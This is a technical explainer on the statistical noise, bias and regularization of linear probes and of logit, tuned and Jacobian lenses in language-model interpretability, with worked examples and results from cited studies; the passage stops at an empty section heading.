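# Regularization and estimator variance in fitted linear probes and lenses

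## Probes and lenses as estimates from data

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute and how, use linear probes and lenses to find out whether a language model's internal numbers carry a piece of information, such as the year a person was born, or which words a half-finished computation is heading towards. Each tool is essentially a linear map from those numbers to something a person can read. For all but one of the tools below, researchers estimate the map from data, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different map, just as polling different people would have given a somewhat different result.

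Interpretability papers have not always treated their results as estimates from data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argued for treating the results of circuit discovery, the search for the sub-network behind a given behaviour, in this way. They found that small changes in the input data or the settings produced very different circuits, and they urged researchers to report stability routinely. The same argument applies to probes and lenses, where it is easier to work out because much of the theory is textbook regression.

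### The vectors and the four readouts

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of d numbers, called the activation. In Llama-2-7B, which interpretability researchers often study, d is 4,096. The activations discussed here come from the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector encodes little more than the current token in early layers, but by the last layer it holds the information the model uses to predict the next token.

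To make a prediction, the model first normalizes the final vector to a standard scale. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a fixed matrix U with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This yields one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

A linear probe leaves the model's own output machinery aside. It predicts a label or a quantity from an activation h:

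ŷ = w · h + b

Here w is a vector of d weights, b is a single offset, and ŷ is the prediction. For a yes-or-no label, the analyst passes the score through a logistic function to get a probability. To fit the probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, records the activation and correct label for each, and picks the w and b that minimize the prediction error. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted a probe for birth years in Llama-2-7B using 8,000 prompts about named people. The estimand is what they would have got from an infinite supply of such prompts. For a probe, this is the set of weights with the lowest expected error over whatever population of prompts the researcher sampled from.

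The logit lens needs no labels and no fitting. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It applies the model's last two steps to an activation from the middle of the network, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U norm(h))

The readout is a ranked list of tokens. It makes sense only if the middle layer already stores a concept along the direction the concept will have at the output, which is how *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states the assumption. The assumption holds reasonably well in late layers and badly in early ones.

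Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, put a correction in front of it. Their tuned lens has an affine map for each layer, made up of a d × d matrix A and an offset vector c:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U norm(A h + c))

A and c, the matrix and offset of an affine map, were trained to make the readout match the model's own final distribution. The mismatch was measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Because the target is the model's own output, every token position in a body of text can serve as a training example without labeling. The estimand is the affine map with the lowest expected divergence over all text of that kind.

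The Jacobian lens, or J-lens for short, also puts a matrix in front of the logit lens, but obtains it from the model's derivatives. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defined it as

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J h)), where J = average of ∂h′/∂h

and h′ is the final-layer state at the same token position or a later one. The Jacobian ∂h′/∂h is a d × d table of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of a very small nudge to coordinate j of the activation. Because the model is nonlinear, every prompt and position has its own table, and J is the mean over positions and prompts. Setting J to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. The estimand is the mean over the entire corpus, and a mean can be an odd object: Ostrow, Qian and colleagues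 (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it.

| Readout | What an infinite sample would give | Unit of sampling | Fitted numbers | At d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Weights with the lowest expected error on the label | Labelled example | d + 1 | 4,097 |
| Logit lens | Nothing to estimate | None | 0 | 0 |
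| Tuned lens, one layer | Affine map with the lowest expected divergence from the final output | Token position | d² + d | 16,781,312 |
| Jacobian lens, one layer | Mean derivative over the corpus | Prompt | d² | 16,777,216 |

Labelled examples, token positions and prompts supply different amounts of data, so the last column does not imply that both fitted lenses are thousands of times noisier than a probe. The birth-year probe had 8,000 labelled examples for 4,097 unknowns, fewer than two per unknown. A tuned lens has 4,096 times as many unknowns, but text is easy to obtain and each token position provides a target probability for every word in the vocabulary. For a Jacobian lens, a single prompt provides a value for all 16.8 million entries, and further prompts only reduce the noise in the average. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens.

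The number of units in a dataset can exceed the number of independent units. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, an author and a vocabulary, so a tuned lens is estimated less precisely from a million tokens in 500 documents than from a million tokens in 500,000 documents. The table gives the prompt, not the token, as the unit for the Jacobian lens because positions within a prompt are correlated, and how far the average would move on a fresh sample depends mostly on the number of separate prompts.

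### Bias and variance

Suppose a researcher could repeat a fit many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. The estimator's variance is the average squared distance between a refit and the mean of all refits. Its bias is the difference between that mean and the estimand.

For a single weight the two add up to the total error. Write θ for the estimand, θ̂ for the estimate from one sample, and m for the mean of θ̂ over samples. Then

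θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − m) + (m − θ)

and squaring both sides gives

(θ̂ − θ)² = (θ̂ − m)² + 2(θ̂ − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)²

Now average over samples. The factor (m − θ) is a constant, and (θ̂ − m) averages to zero by the definition of m, so the middle term vanishes. What remains is

mean squared error = variance + squared bias

Suppose a weight's estimand is 2, and four equally likely samples give estimates of 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their mean is 2, so there is no bias. Each estimate is off by 1, so the variance and the mean squared error are both 1. Multiplying every estimate by 0.8 before using it is a simple case of shrinkage, which means pulling an estimate towards a fixed target, here zero. Shrinkage is a kind of regularization, which is any constraint or penalty that adds some bias to reduce variance.

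| Procedure | Four estimates | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplied by 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 2.4, 2.4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| As fitted, four times the data | 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Multiplied by 0.8, four times the data | 1.2, 1.2, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

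A small amount of shrinkage reduces the estimator's error, but too much increases it. With four times the data, even the factor of 0.8 increases the error, because the reduction in variance no longer makes up for the added bias. The right amount of regularization therefore depends on the sample, and a setting that worked well for one probe is weak evidence that it will suit another.

The logit lens is at the far end of this trade-off. It has no variance because it is not fitted to data, but its predictions can still be far from the model's own. Belrose and colleagues compared its token probabilities, averaged over text, with those of the final layer in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and found a divergence of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from one family, differed by 0.0068 bits.

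### Three errors with different cures

Mean squared error measures an estimate's distance from θ, so it can be low even when θ is not the quantity the researcher wanted. For example, a researcher who wants a direction for favourable sentiment might fit a probe to activations from reviews, but the θ that the probe estimates may not be that direction.

With only forty reviews, the favourable ones may happen to run longer, and the fitted weights will then respond to length as well as sentiment. This sampling noise would be different in another forty reviews, and it averages out as the researcher collects more. The noise is easy to see in the birth-year probe. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of their prompts, the unregularized probe had a squared error of 0.05 on the prompts it was fitted to and 0.38 on the held-out ones, on a scale where always guessing the average year would score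 about 1.

Regularization bias comes from the researcher's choice of constraint. In the example above, if the researcher multiplies the weight by 0.8 at every sample size, the estimate converges to 1.6, although the estimand is 2. The researcher can remove this bias by relaxing the constraint as the sample grows.

Suppose all the favourable reviews are about films and all the unfavourable ones are about restaurants. Ten million more such reviews would give the researcher an extremely precise direction, but it would still mix sentiment with the difference between films and restaurants. The estimand is wrong, and a penalty does not reliably fix that. Testing on held-out reviews does not reveal the problem, because those reviews have the same flaw. To fix it, the researcher needs different data or a different quantity to estimate.

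*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied directions that separate prompts framed as an evaluation from prompts framed as real deployment. Each framing consists of a wrapper, which is text placed around the task. Two directions from the same pair of wrappers, fitted on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two directions from different pairs of wrappers had a cosine of only 0.3749, an angle of roughly 68 degrees. The first figure shows that the direction is very stable for one particular wording, but not that it is the model's general representation of being under evaluation. The noise was low because the design kept the task text fixed within each comparison. On another group's contrastive examples, which vary in their surface form, a direction from a single item had a cosine of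 just 0.138 with the direction from the full set.

In research on perceptual distance, *JLD* (2026) fitted a Jacobian lens to an image encoder using 100 calibration images and kept a small subspace of it. Subspaces from lenses fitted to each half of the images overlapped the original by 0.935 to 0.963, where 1 means that two subspaces coincide. Differentiating the next block's output instead of the encoder's final output lowered the overlap to 0.510. In this experiment, the choice of output affected the subspace far more than the choice of calibration images.

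In language models, regression and differentiation also estimate different quantities. A least-squares map from activations to final-layer states converges on the best-fitting slope, while a Jacobian lens converges on the average derivative. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two are equal when activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Otherwise they can differ in the population itself, so more data would not remove the difference. An estimate of either quantity is a mistake only when a researcher presents it as the other. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Neel Nanda, 2026) explains the difference with a model that is processing the concept of basketball. A regression predicts what the final layer will contain given that basketball is present now, so it includes everything that usually goes along with basketball. A Jacobian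 measures what the model would become more likely to say if the concept were very slightly stronger.

### Why a noisy direction matters more than a noisy prediction

Noisy weights are often acceptable in ordinary prediction. A spam filter, for example, only needs to catch spam. Interpretability researchers, however, use the weights themselves. They measure the angle between two probe directions to argue that a model represents two concepts in similar ways, and they change an activation along a direction to see whether the model's output changes. Both uses depend on the probe's direction, which its accuracy constrains only loosely.

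A noisy fit can give nearly correct scores even when its direction is far off. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the correct weights are (1, 0). A fit that returns (1, 1) is wrong in direction by 45 degrees, but it shifts a typical score by only about 0.01, which is too little to show up in most accuracy figures.

In high dimensions, small errors in individual weights can add up to a large error in direction. Suppose the correct direction has length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, so that a typical weight is about 0.016, and fitting adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each weight. The squared length of the error is then about 4,096 × 0.02² = 1.64, and the cosine between the fitted and correct directions is about 1/√(1 + 1.64) = 0.62, an angle of 52 degrees. The cosine between two independent refits would be even lower,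 about 1/2.64 = 0.38.

Probe directions fitted to different samples can agree poorly in practice. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its topics in half twenty times and fitted a direction to each half. For English text in one model, E2B, agreement between halves was 0.516 for the logistic probe's weights and 0.858 for a difference-of-means probe, whose direction is the mean activation of one class minus that of the other. For Yoruba, the figures were −0.016 and 0.105, so neither method recovered a repeatable direction. The comparison used a single fixed penalty and layers not selected for probe stability, so the ranking of the two methods may not hold in other settings. These choices less easily explain how much the logistic probe's direction changed between halves.

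When the training sample is very small, a probe's accuracy can be much more reliable than its direction. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), each probe had 2,049 parameters and 64 training examples. Separating so few points in so many dimensions is easy, and the paper warns that accuracy may be robust while the direction is noisy enough to contaminate any analysis of angles. To check for this, the paper uses a bootstrap, which resamples the training pairs with replacement and refits the probe 200 times. It calls a direction stable if the refits have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. This is a sensible minimum check, but every resample draws on the same 32 pairs, so it probably understates how far a fresh sample would move the direction.

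Probe directions can disagree for reasons other than noise. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fitted three kinds of linear probe to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. Their best balanced accuracies were 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, but the average absolute cosine between their directions ranged from 0.022 to 0.296, depending on the pair. The three methods treat correlations among activation coordinates differently, so they estimate different quantities and would still disagree with unlimited data. Anyone who claims to have found "the" direction for a concept therefore has to say which method they used.

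Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that high accuracy also does not show whether the model uses the direction at all. Interventions can test that, but they are also the most affected by errors in the direction. Nanda expects averaged Jacobians to give noisy directions, and thinks the error matters more for intervening than for reading. In the 52-degree example, a researcher who tries to delete a concept by removing the activation's component along the fitted direction would remove only about 38% of the concept, and would disturb unrelated parts of the activation. If the model's behaviour then barely changed, the researcher might conclude that the model does not use the concept, even though most of it was still there.

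## How sample size and dimension set the noise of a least-squares probe

Ordinary least squares fits a probe by choosing the weights that minimize total squared error, with no regularization penalty. The probe's sampling noise depends on the number of examples n, the number of coordinates d, the spread of the activations, and the variation in the label that the activations don't predict.

### Where the noise gathers

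Put the n activations in the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, and subtract the means so that the offset b drops out. Suppose that

y = Xw + ε

where w is the estimand and ε is the part of the labels that no linear function of the activations predicts. Assume that the entries of ε are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The least-squares weights are

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

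The error term averages to zero, so the estimate is unbiased. For a given X, its covariance is

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ · σ²I · X(XᵀX)⁻¹ = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

The principal directions of the activations are perpendicular axes along which the activations' components are uncorrelated. If the activations have variance s along one of these axes and n is much larger than d, then XᵀX is about ns along that axis, so the fitted weight along it has a variance of about σ²/(ns).

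With σ² = 1 and 100,000 examples, the weight along a direction with s = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.003. Along a direction with s = 0.0001, it is about 0.32, a hundred times larger. When activations vary little along a direction, the data contain little evidence about how the label changes along it, so the least-squares estimate of that weight is noisy.

Language model activations have many low-variance directions, along which a least-squares probe's weights are noisy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied probes for true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 coordinates. The effective dimension of the data was below 100, which leaves thousands of these low-variance directions.

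### Examples per dimension

A noisy weight matters less for prediction if the activations vary little along its axis. For a new activation x, the noise in the score has variance σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Nodet and George use this textbook result in *Sampling and response noise epistemic uncertainties* to measure the uncertainty of individual predictions. On average over new activations, an axis with variance s contributes s × σ²/(ns) = σ²/n to this variance. The s cancels, so all d axes contribute equally and the total is about σ²d/n.

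For Gaussian activations there is an exact version. The average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is then the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix divided by n − d − 1, which gives

excess prediction error = σ²d/(n − d − 1)

This excess error adds to σ², the error that would remain even with the correct weights. At d = 4,096, the excess is 4.54σ² with 5,000 examples, 0.69σ² with 10,000 and 0.04σ² with 100,000. With 5,000 examples, the probe has more data points than weights, but most of its held-out error is still sampling noise.

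We can check the formula against the birth-year probe from the previous section. Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of their prompts and fitted the probe on the remaining 6,400. Least squares lowers the expected training error to σ²(1 − d/n), here 0.36σ², so their training error of 0.05 implies a σ² of about 0.139. The formula then predicts an excess error of 1.78σ² and a held-out error of 0.139 × 2.78, or about 0.39. They measured 0.38. The match is partly luck, because the activations are not Gaussian and the published figures are rounded, but sampling noise alone seems enough to explain the gap between 0.05 and 0.38.

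### The peak at n = d

As n falls towards d, the excess error grows without limit. When there are barely more examples than coordinates, the sample by chance varies very little along some directions, and inverting XᵀX turns those small variances into very large weights. At n = d the probe can fit every training label exactly, including the noise, however large the weights have to be.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions (n < d), infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels perfectly. Standard software usually returns the shortest, called the minimum-norm solution. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, derived its error for large n and d with a fixed ratio c = d/n. The noise term is σ²/(c − 1), which shrinks again as n falls further below d, because with more dimensions per example the fit can match the noise in the labels using smaller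 weights.

A minimum-norm solution is biased because it uses only directions that appear in the training activations and misses any signal outside them. When activations vary equally in all directions, the share of the signal it misses is on average 1 − n/d.

| Examples, at d = 4,096 | d/n | Excess error from noise | Share of signal missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4.00 | 0.33σ² | 75% |
| 2,048 | 2.00 | 1.00σ² | 50% |
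| 4,000 | 1.02 | 42σ² | 2% |
| 4,200 | 0.98 | 40σ² | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 4.54σ² | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.69σ² | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.04σ² | 0 |

A researcher with 4,200 examples could often get better predictions by discarding half of them. A ridge penalty, covered in a later section, is a much better remedy. The peak also complicates comparisons between layers or models, because two probes fitted on the same number of examples can differ greatly in noise if one model has wider activations.

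Probes fitted with n < d have a further problem for interpretation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A minimum-norm probe is a clear case of non-identifiability, because its direction is one of many that fit the training data perfectly, and the software returns it only because its weight vector has the smallest norm.

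### When a few directions dominate

The last column of the table assumes equal variance in every direction, which real activations do not have. Li and Sonthalia studied the simplest exception, in which one direction has variance 1 + γ and all the others have variance 1. This change greatly affects the excess error of a correctly specified linear model below n = d, but has no effect above n = d because the variances cancel as before.

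They call overfitting benign if the excess error goes to zero as d/n grows, tempered if it settles at a positive value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. When the label depends only on the dominant direction, how γ compares with d/n determines which of these occurs. The table shows values from their formula at d/n = 64, for example 64 examples in 4,096 dimensions, with no noise in the labels.

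| Extra variance γ | Excess error | As a share of the label's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 64 | 16.0 | 25% |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | below 0.001% |

As the strength γ of the dominant direction increases, the error grows much larger and then nearly disappears. The minimum-norm fit spreads its weight over all the directions in the training activations, so it underestimates the weight on the dominant one. A moderate γ magnifies that mistake in every prediction. When γ is very large, the dominant direction is so prominent in the training activations that the fit estimates its weight almost correctly.

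"Catastrophic" here refers to absolute error. The label's variance also grows with γ in this model, and the error falls steadily as a share of that variance. Probe labels usually have a fixed scale, so the last column is the better guide to how a probe would perform.

The good outcome also depends on the label aligning with the dominant direction. If the concept lies entirely in the other directions, the fit still misses 98% of it, however large γ is. Li and Sonthalia also found that overfitting is never benign when the label depends on the dominant direction with a different weight from the rest, even if training and test data come from the same source. If the label's dependence on the dominant direction changes between training and test data, a strong dominant direction makes the overfitting catastrophic. That dependence could change when a probe trained on one kind of text is used on another.

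### Tokens from one text are not independent samples

In all these formulas, the sample size is the number of independent examples, but researchers often fit probes to every token of a set of texts, and tokens from the same text are correlated.

Suppose each text has m tokens, and the errors of any two tokens in the same text have correlation ρ. The sum of the m errors has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where independent errors would give mσ². A dataset of n tokens is therefore worth about

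n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 texts of 128 tokens with ρ = 0.1, this is 128,000/13.7, or about 9,300. At d = 4,096, the excess error would be 0.03σ² for 128,000 independent tokens and about 0.78σ² for 9,300.

Longer texts help very little. With 1,000 texts and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 10,000, however long the texts are. Spreading the tokens over more texts helps far more. For example, 10,000 texts of 13 tokens each are equivalent to about 59,000 independent tokens.

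The formula is exact for an average but only approximate for a probe. For a single weight, the relevant ρ is roughly the correlation between two tokens' activations multiplied by the correlation between their label errors. This ρ tends to be high when the label applies to the whole text, such as a review's sentiment, and lower when each token has its own label, such as its part of speech.

### Splitting by document

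Correlation between tokens also distorts the test for overfitting. If a researcher splits tokens into training and test sets at random, nearly every test token has neighbours from its own text in the training set, so the probe can score well by using features specific to that text.

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2025), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, calculated how much correlation between training and test points lowers the measured error, for Gaussian data in which the label errors are correlated in the same way as the inputs. If the training points predict a share r of a test point's variance, the measured error is close to (1 − r) times the error on independent data. At r = 0.3, the measured error would be about 30% too low.

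Generalized cross-validation estimates held-out error by scaling up the training error, so it needs no held-out data. For an unpenalized fit, it multiplies the training error by 1/(1 − d/n)². This multiplier is 7.7 for the birth-year probe, which gives the same 0.39 as the calculation above. When samples are correlated, however, n overstates the amount of data, so the multiplier is too small. It is 1.07 when n is 128,000 tokens, but would be about 3.2 if n were 9,300.

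Atanasov and colleagues show that ordinary generalized cross-validation (GCV) fails on correlated samples. By their formulas, its error estimate is too low, which also leads researchers to choose the wrong ridge penalty. Their corrected version, CorrGCV, is accurate in high dimensions but requires an estimate of the correlations between samples. It also works only if the label errors share those correlations, which there is little reason to expect for probes. If they don't, no correction of this type exists unless the researcher already knows the noise level.

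The simpler solution is to put each text entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, and to do the same in each fold of cross-validation. The split should group examples by whatever they share, which is not always a document. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, kept all the answers to each TruthfulQA question on the same side of the split. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted directions that predict which of two chatbot responses a person prefers. In a synthetic test where many preference pairs reused the same responses, they held out whole prompts with all their responses, because a fitted model could otherwise have memorized which response wins.

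Even a grouped split doesn't reveal a flaw that runs through the whole dataset, as in the earlier example of film and restaurant reviews. Eldagla and colleagues found that the public code for an earlier method formatted rejected responses as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and preferred responses as ordinary text. Held-out accuracy was about 0.98 because the brackets were in the held-out data too. Accuracy fell to about 0.59 after they fixed the formatting.

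### A stable score with an unstable direction

The two-coordinate example in the previous section had nearly correct scores but a poor direction. This difference can be much larger in high dimensions, because each direction's variance cancels out of the noise in the score but not out of the noise in the weights. Suppose 100 directions have variance 1 and the other 3,996 have variance 0.001. The correct weight vector has length 1 and lies in the span of the first 100 directions, and σ² = 1. With 100,000 independent examples, the noise adds only about 0.04 to the variance of the score, so the scores of two probes fitted to separate samples would have a correlation of about 0.96. But the squared length of the noise in the weights is about 42, so the cosine between the two probes would be about 0.02.

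Eldagla and colleagues saw a milder version of this in real data. They split 941 users in half and fitted a 4,096-dimensional direction to each half. The cosine between the two directions was 0.372, but their scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.924. On held-out pairs from one half, the direction fitted to that half had an accuracy of 0.6717, and the direction fitted to the other half had an accuracy of 0.6697. They used a logistic loss with a light ridge penalty, so the least-squares formulas do not apply exactly, but the results follow the pattern those formulas predict.

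Which comparison is appropriate depends on the claim. Ying and colleagues weighted the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The covariance-weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores, so differences along axes where the activations barely vary barely affect it. It predicted how well a truth probe from one domain would work in another with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The weighted version is therefore the better measure of whether two probes will classify alike. It can mislead a researcher who plans to add a probe's direction to an activation, because the intervention also moves the activation along the low-variance axes, where the probe's weights are noisy.

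### Measuring the noise by refitting

For least squares with n above d, a researcher can estimate the variance of the probe's weights from a single fit. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − d estimates the label noise variance σ², and the covariance of the weights is then σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Nodet and George compare this formula with the jackknife, which leaves out one example at a time and has a closed form for linear regression. In their simulations with a small neural network, the jackknife tracked the total variance from redrawing both inputs and labels, even when some inputs had noisier labels than others. The standard formula covers only label noise, and was accurate only when that noise was the same for all inputs. When tokens within a text are correlated, the jackknife has to leave out a whole text at a time.

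Refitting the probe is a more general way to estimate its noise. A researcher can refit it on bootstrap samples of whole texts, or on two halves of the data that share no texts. The spread of each test activation's score across refits measures the noise in the score, and the cosines between the refitted weight vectors measure the noise in the direction.

Bootstrapping and halving the data can both mislead near n = d. A bootstrap sample repeats some examples, so it contains only about 63% of the distinct ones. For a probe with 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 3,160, so every refit has fewer distinct examples than dimensions and falls on the other side of the peak from the original. With 10,000 examples, the probe has an excess error of 0.69σ², but a probe fitted to half of them has 4.54σ², more than six times as much. At 100,000 examples, halving roughly doubles the noise,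 as expected.

When halving the sample does double the noise, a standard correction uses the cosine r between halves to estimate the expected cosine between two full-sized samples as 2r/(1 + r). For the cosine of 0.372 above, this gives about 0.54. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* uses this correction but warns that its assumptions may not hold for activations.

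Refitting measures different kinds of variation depending on what changes between fits. Eldagla and colleagues found a cosine of 0.9999 between fits that differed only in their random starting point, 0.865 between fits on different training and test splits of the same users, and 0.372 between fits on separate halves of the sample. The first figure shows only that the optimizer had converged. The training sets behind the second overlap heavily, so only the third gives a fair idea of how much the direction would change with new users, although each half is smaller than the full sample.

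Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied probes that separate examples of a concept from randomly chosen ones. Across images, tables, text and multimodal models, the variance of the fitted direction fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They kept the concept examples fixed, so this variance excludes the noise from choosing them. They also measured the share of inputs for which a small step along the direction raises the model's score for a class. In most settings, the variance of this share stayed about the same as N grew, even though the direction became less noisy. They attribute this largely to inputs near the threshold between raising and lowering the score, which keep switching from one side to the other. Averaging the share over independent runs reduced its variance.

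Refits also give a baseline for comparing two concepts. Even two estimates of the same direction will have a cosine below 1, so *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between two directions with the cosine between estimates of each direction from separate halves of the patients. Eldagla and colleagues used the same method to show that directions from two language models' texts differed by more than estimation noise. They had each model write contrasting texts for six concepts. Directions from separate halves of one model's texts had an average cosine of about 0.95, compared with 0.667 for directions from different models' texts. For the concept of repetition, the cosine between the two models' directions was −0.248.

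There is no agreed standard for how stable a result must be. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 bootstrap samples and, tentatively, an average overlap of 0.8 between the circuits found. The circuits in their study averaged 0.561. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, directions in the middle and late layers generally passed the cosine threshold of 0.8, while those in the first six layers averaged 0.74 to 0.80. The concepts appeared furthest apart in the first layer, so the paper advises caution about the angles there.

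As with the evaluation wrappers in the previous section, a stable direction may not represent the intended concept. In the study of sentiment across languages, one layer of the AfroLlama model gave Yoruba sentiment directions that agreed at 0.943 between halves of the data, but the sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) gives the same warning about directions for chemical properties, even though nearly all of them had median cosines close to 1 across 100 bootstrap refits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe for the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences that scored above chance in cross-validation, even though the BERT language model it was fitted on had random weights.

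## Logistic probes when the classes can be separated perfectly

Researchers usually use logistic regression instead of least squares to fit the many probes that predict a yes-or-no label, such as whether a statement is true. Logistic regression has a problem similar to the one least squares has at n = d. If a flat boundary separates every positive example from every negative one, the classes are linearly separable, and the unpenalized fit has no solution. With thousands of coordinates per activation, the classes are separable even in fairly large samples.

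### Cover's count of separable labellings

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can split a set of points. The points must be in general position, meaning that in d dimensions no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. Three such points in two dimensions have eight possible two-class labellings, and a line can produce all of them. Four points have 16, and a line can produce 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings a line cannot produce are those in which opposite corners share a label and neighbouring corners differ.

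Write C(n, D) for the number of separable labellings of n points, where D = d + 1 counts the weights and the offset. Cover's argument adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first n points extends to at least one separable labelling of n + 1 points. It extends to two if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Passing through the point uses up one degree of freedom, so C(n, D − 1) labellings have this property. Therefore

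C(n + 1, D) = C(n, D) + C(n, D − 1)

and the solution is

C(n, D) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose D−1)]

The share of the 2ⁿ possible labellings that are separable equals the chance that n − 1 fair coin tosses produce at most D − 1 heads. At d = 4,096, every labelling of up to 4,097 points is separable. The share drops from 98.5% at 8,000 points to exactly 50% at 8,194 and 1.2% at 8,400.

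A researcher who labelled 8,000 prompts by tossing a coin could therefore almost always find a linear probe with 100% training accuracy, so perfect training accuracy at such sizes gives no information about the model.

Each axis along which the activations vary adds equally to the count, however small the variance, because a probe can make up for it with a large weight. The count therefore includes all the thousands of low-variance directions that Ying and colleagues found in Llama-3.3-70B.

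### Why the fit has no finite solution

Give each example a label y of +1 or −1. Logistic regression minimizes the average of

log(1 + exp(−y(w · h + b)))

The probe classifies an example correctly when y(w · h + b) is positive. If it classifies every example correctly, doubling w and b doubles this value for each example and lowers every term of the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss closer to zero but never to zero, so no finite weights minimize the loss. With one example at −1, another at +1 and b = 0, the average loss is 0.313 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10.

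An unregularized logistic probe has a finite solution only if the classes overlap, so that every boundary leaves at least one example on the wrong side. If they don't overlap, software still returns weights, but their norm depends on when the optimizer stopped. The predicted probabilities also depend on the stopping point, because they move towards 0 and 1 as the weights grow.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent the direction of the weight vector, unlike its length, converges. It converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as growth in length with a slow rotation towards this boundary. The rotation is slow because the error in direction shrinks only with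 the logarithm of the loss, so halving the error can mean reducing the loss from 0.001 to 0.000001.

Early stopping ends gradient descent before the probe's direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator. If the weights start at zero, the first step is proportional to the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its label y. When the classes are the same size, this sum points along the difference of the class means. A probe stopped very early is therefore close to a difference-of-means probe, and one stopped very late is close to the maximum-margin separator. The learning rate and the number of steps determine where the probe falls between the two, and other optimizers take different paths.

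The held-out loss can rise while the probe's direction is still improving, because each held-out mistake adds more to the loss as the weights grow. Stopping when the loss starts to rise can therefore end training too early. Soudry and colleagues use their result to explain why further training can help at that stage.

A ridge penalty removes the dependence on stopping time. The probe then minimizes

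average logistic loss + (λ/2)‖w‖²

With all weights at zero, the objective equals log 2, or 0.693, so the best weight vector w cannot be longer than √(1.386/λ), which is 11.8 at λ = 0.01. The penalty also makes the objective strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, and the offset stays finite as long as both classes appear in the data. The penalty also changes the direction of w, so the choice of λ matters even to a researcher who uses only the direction.

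### How much data a finite fit needs

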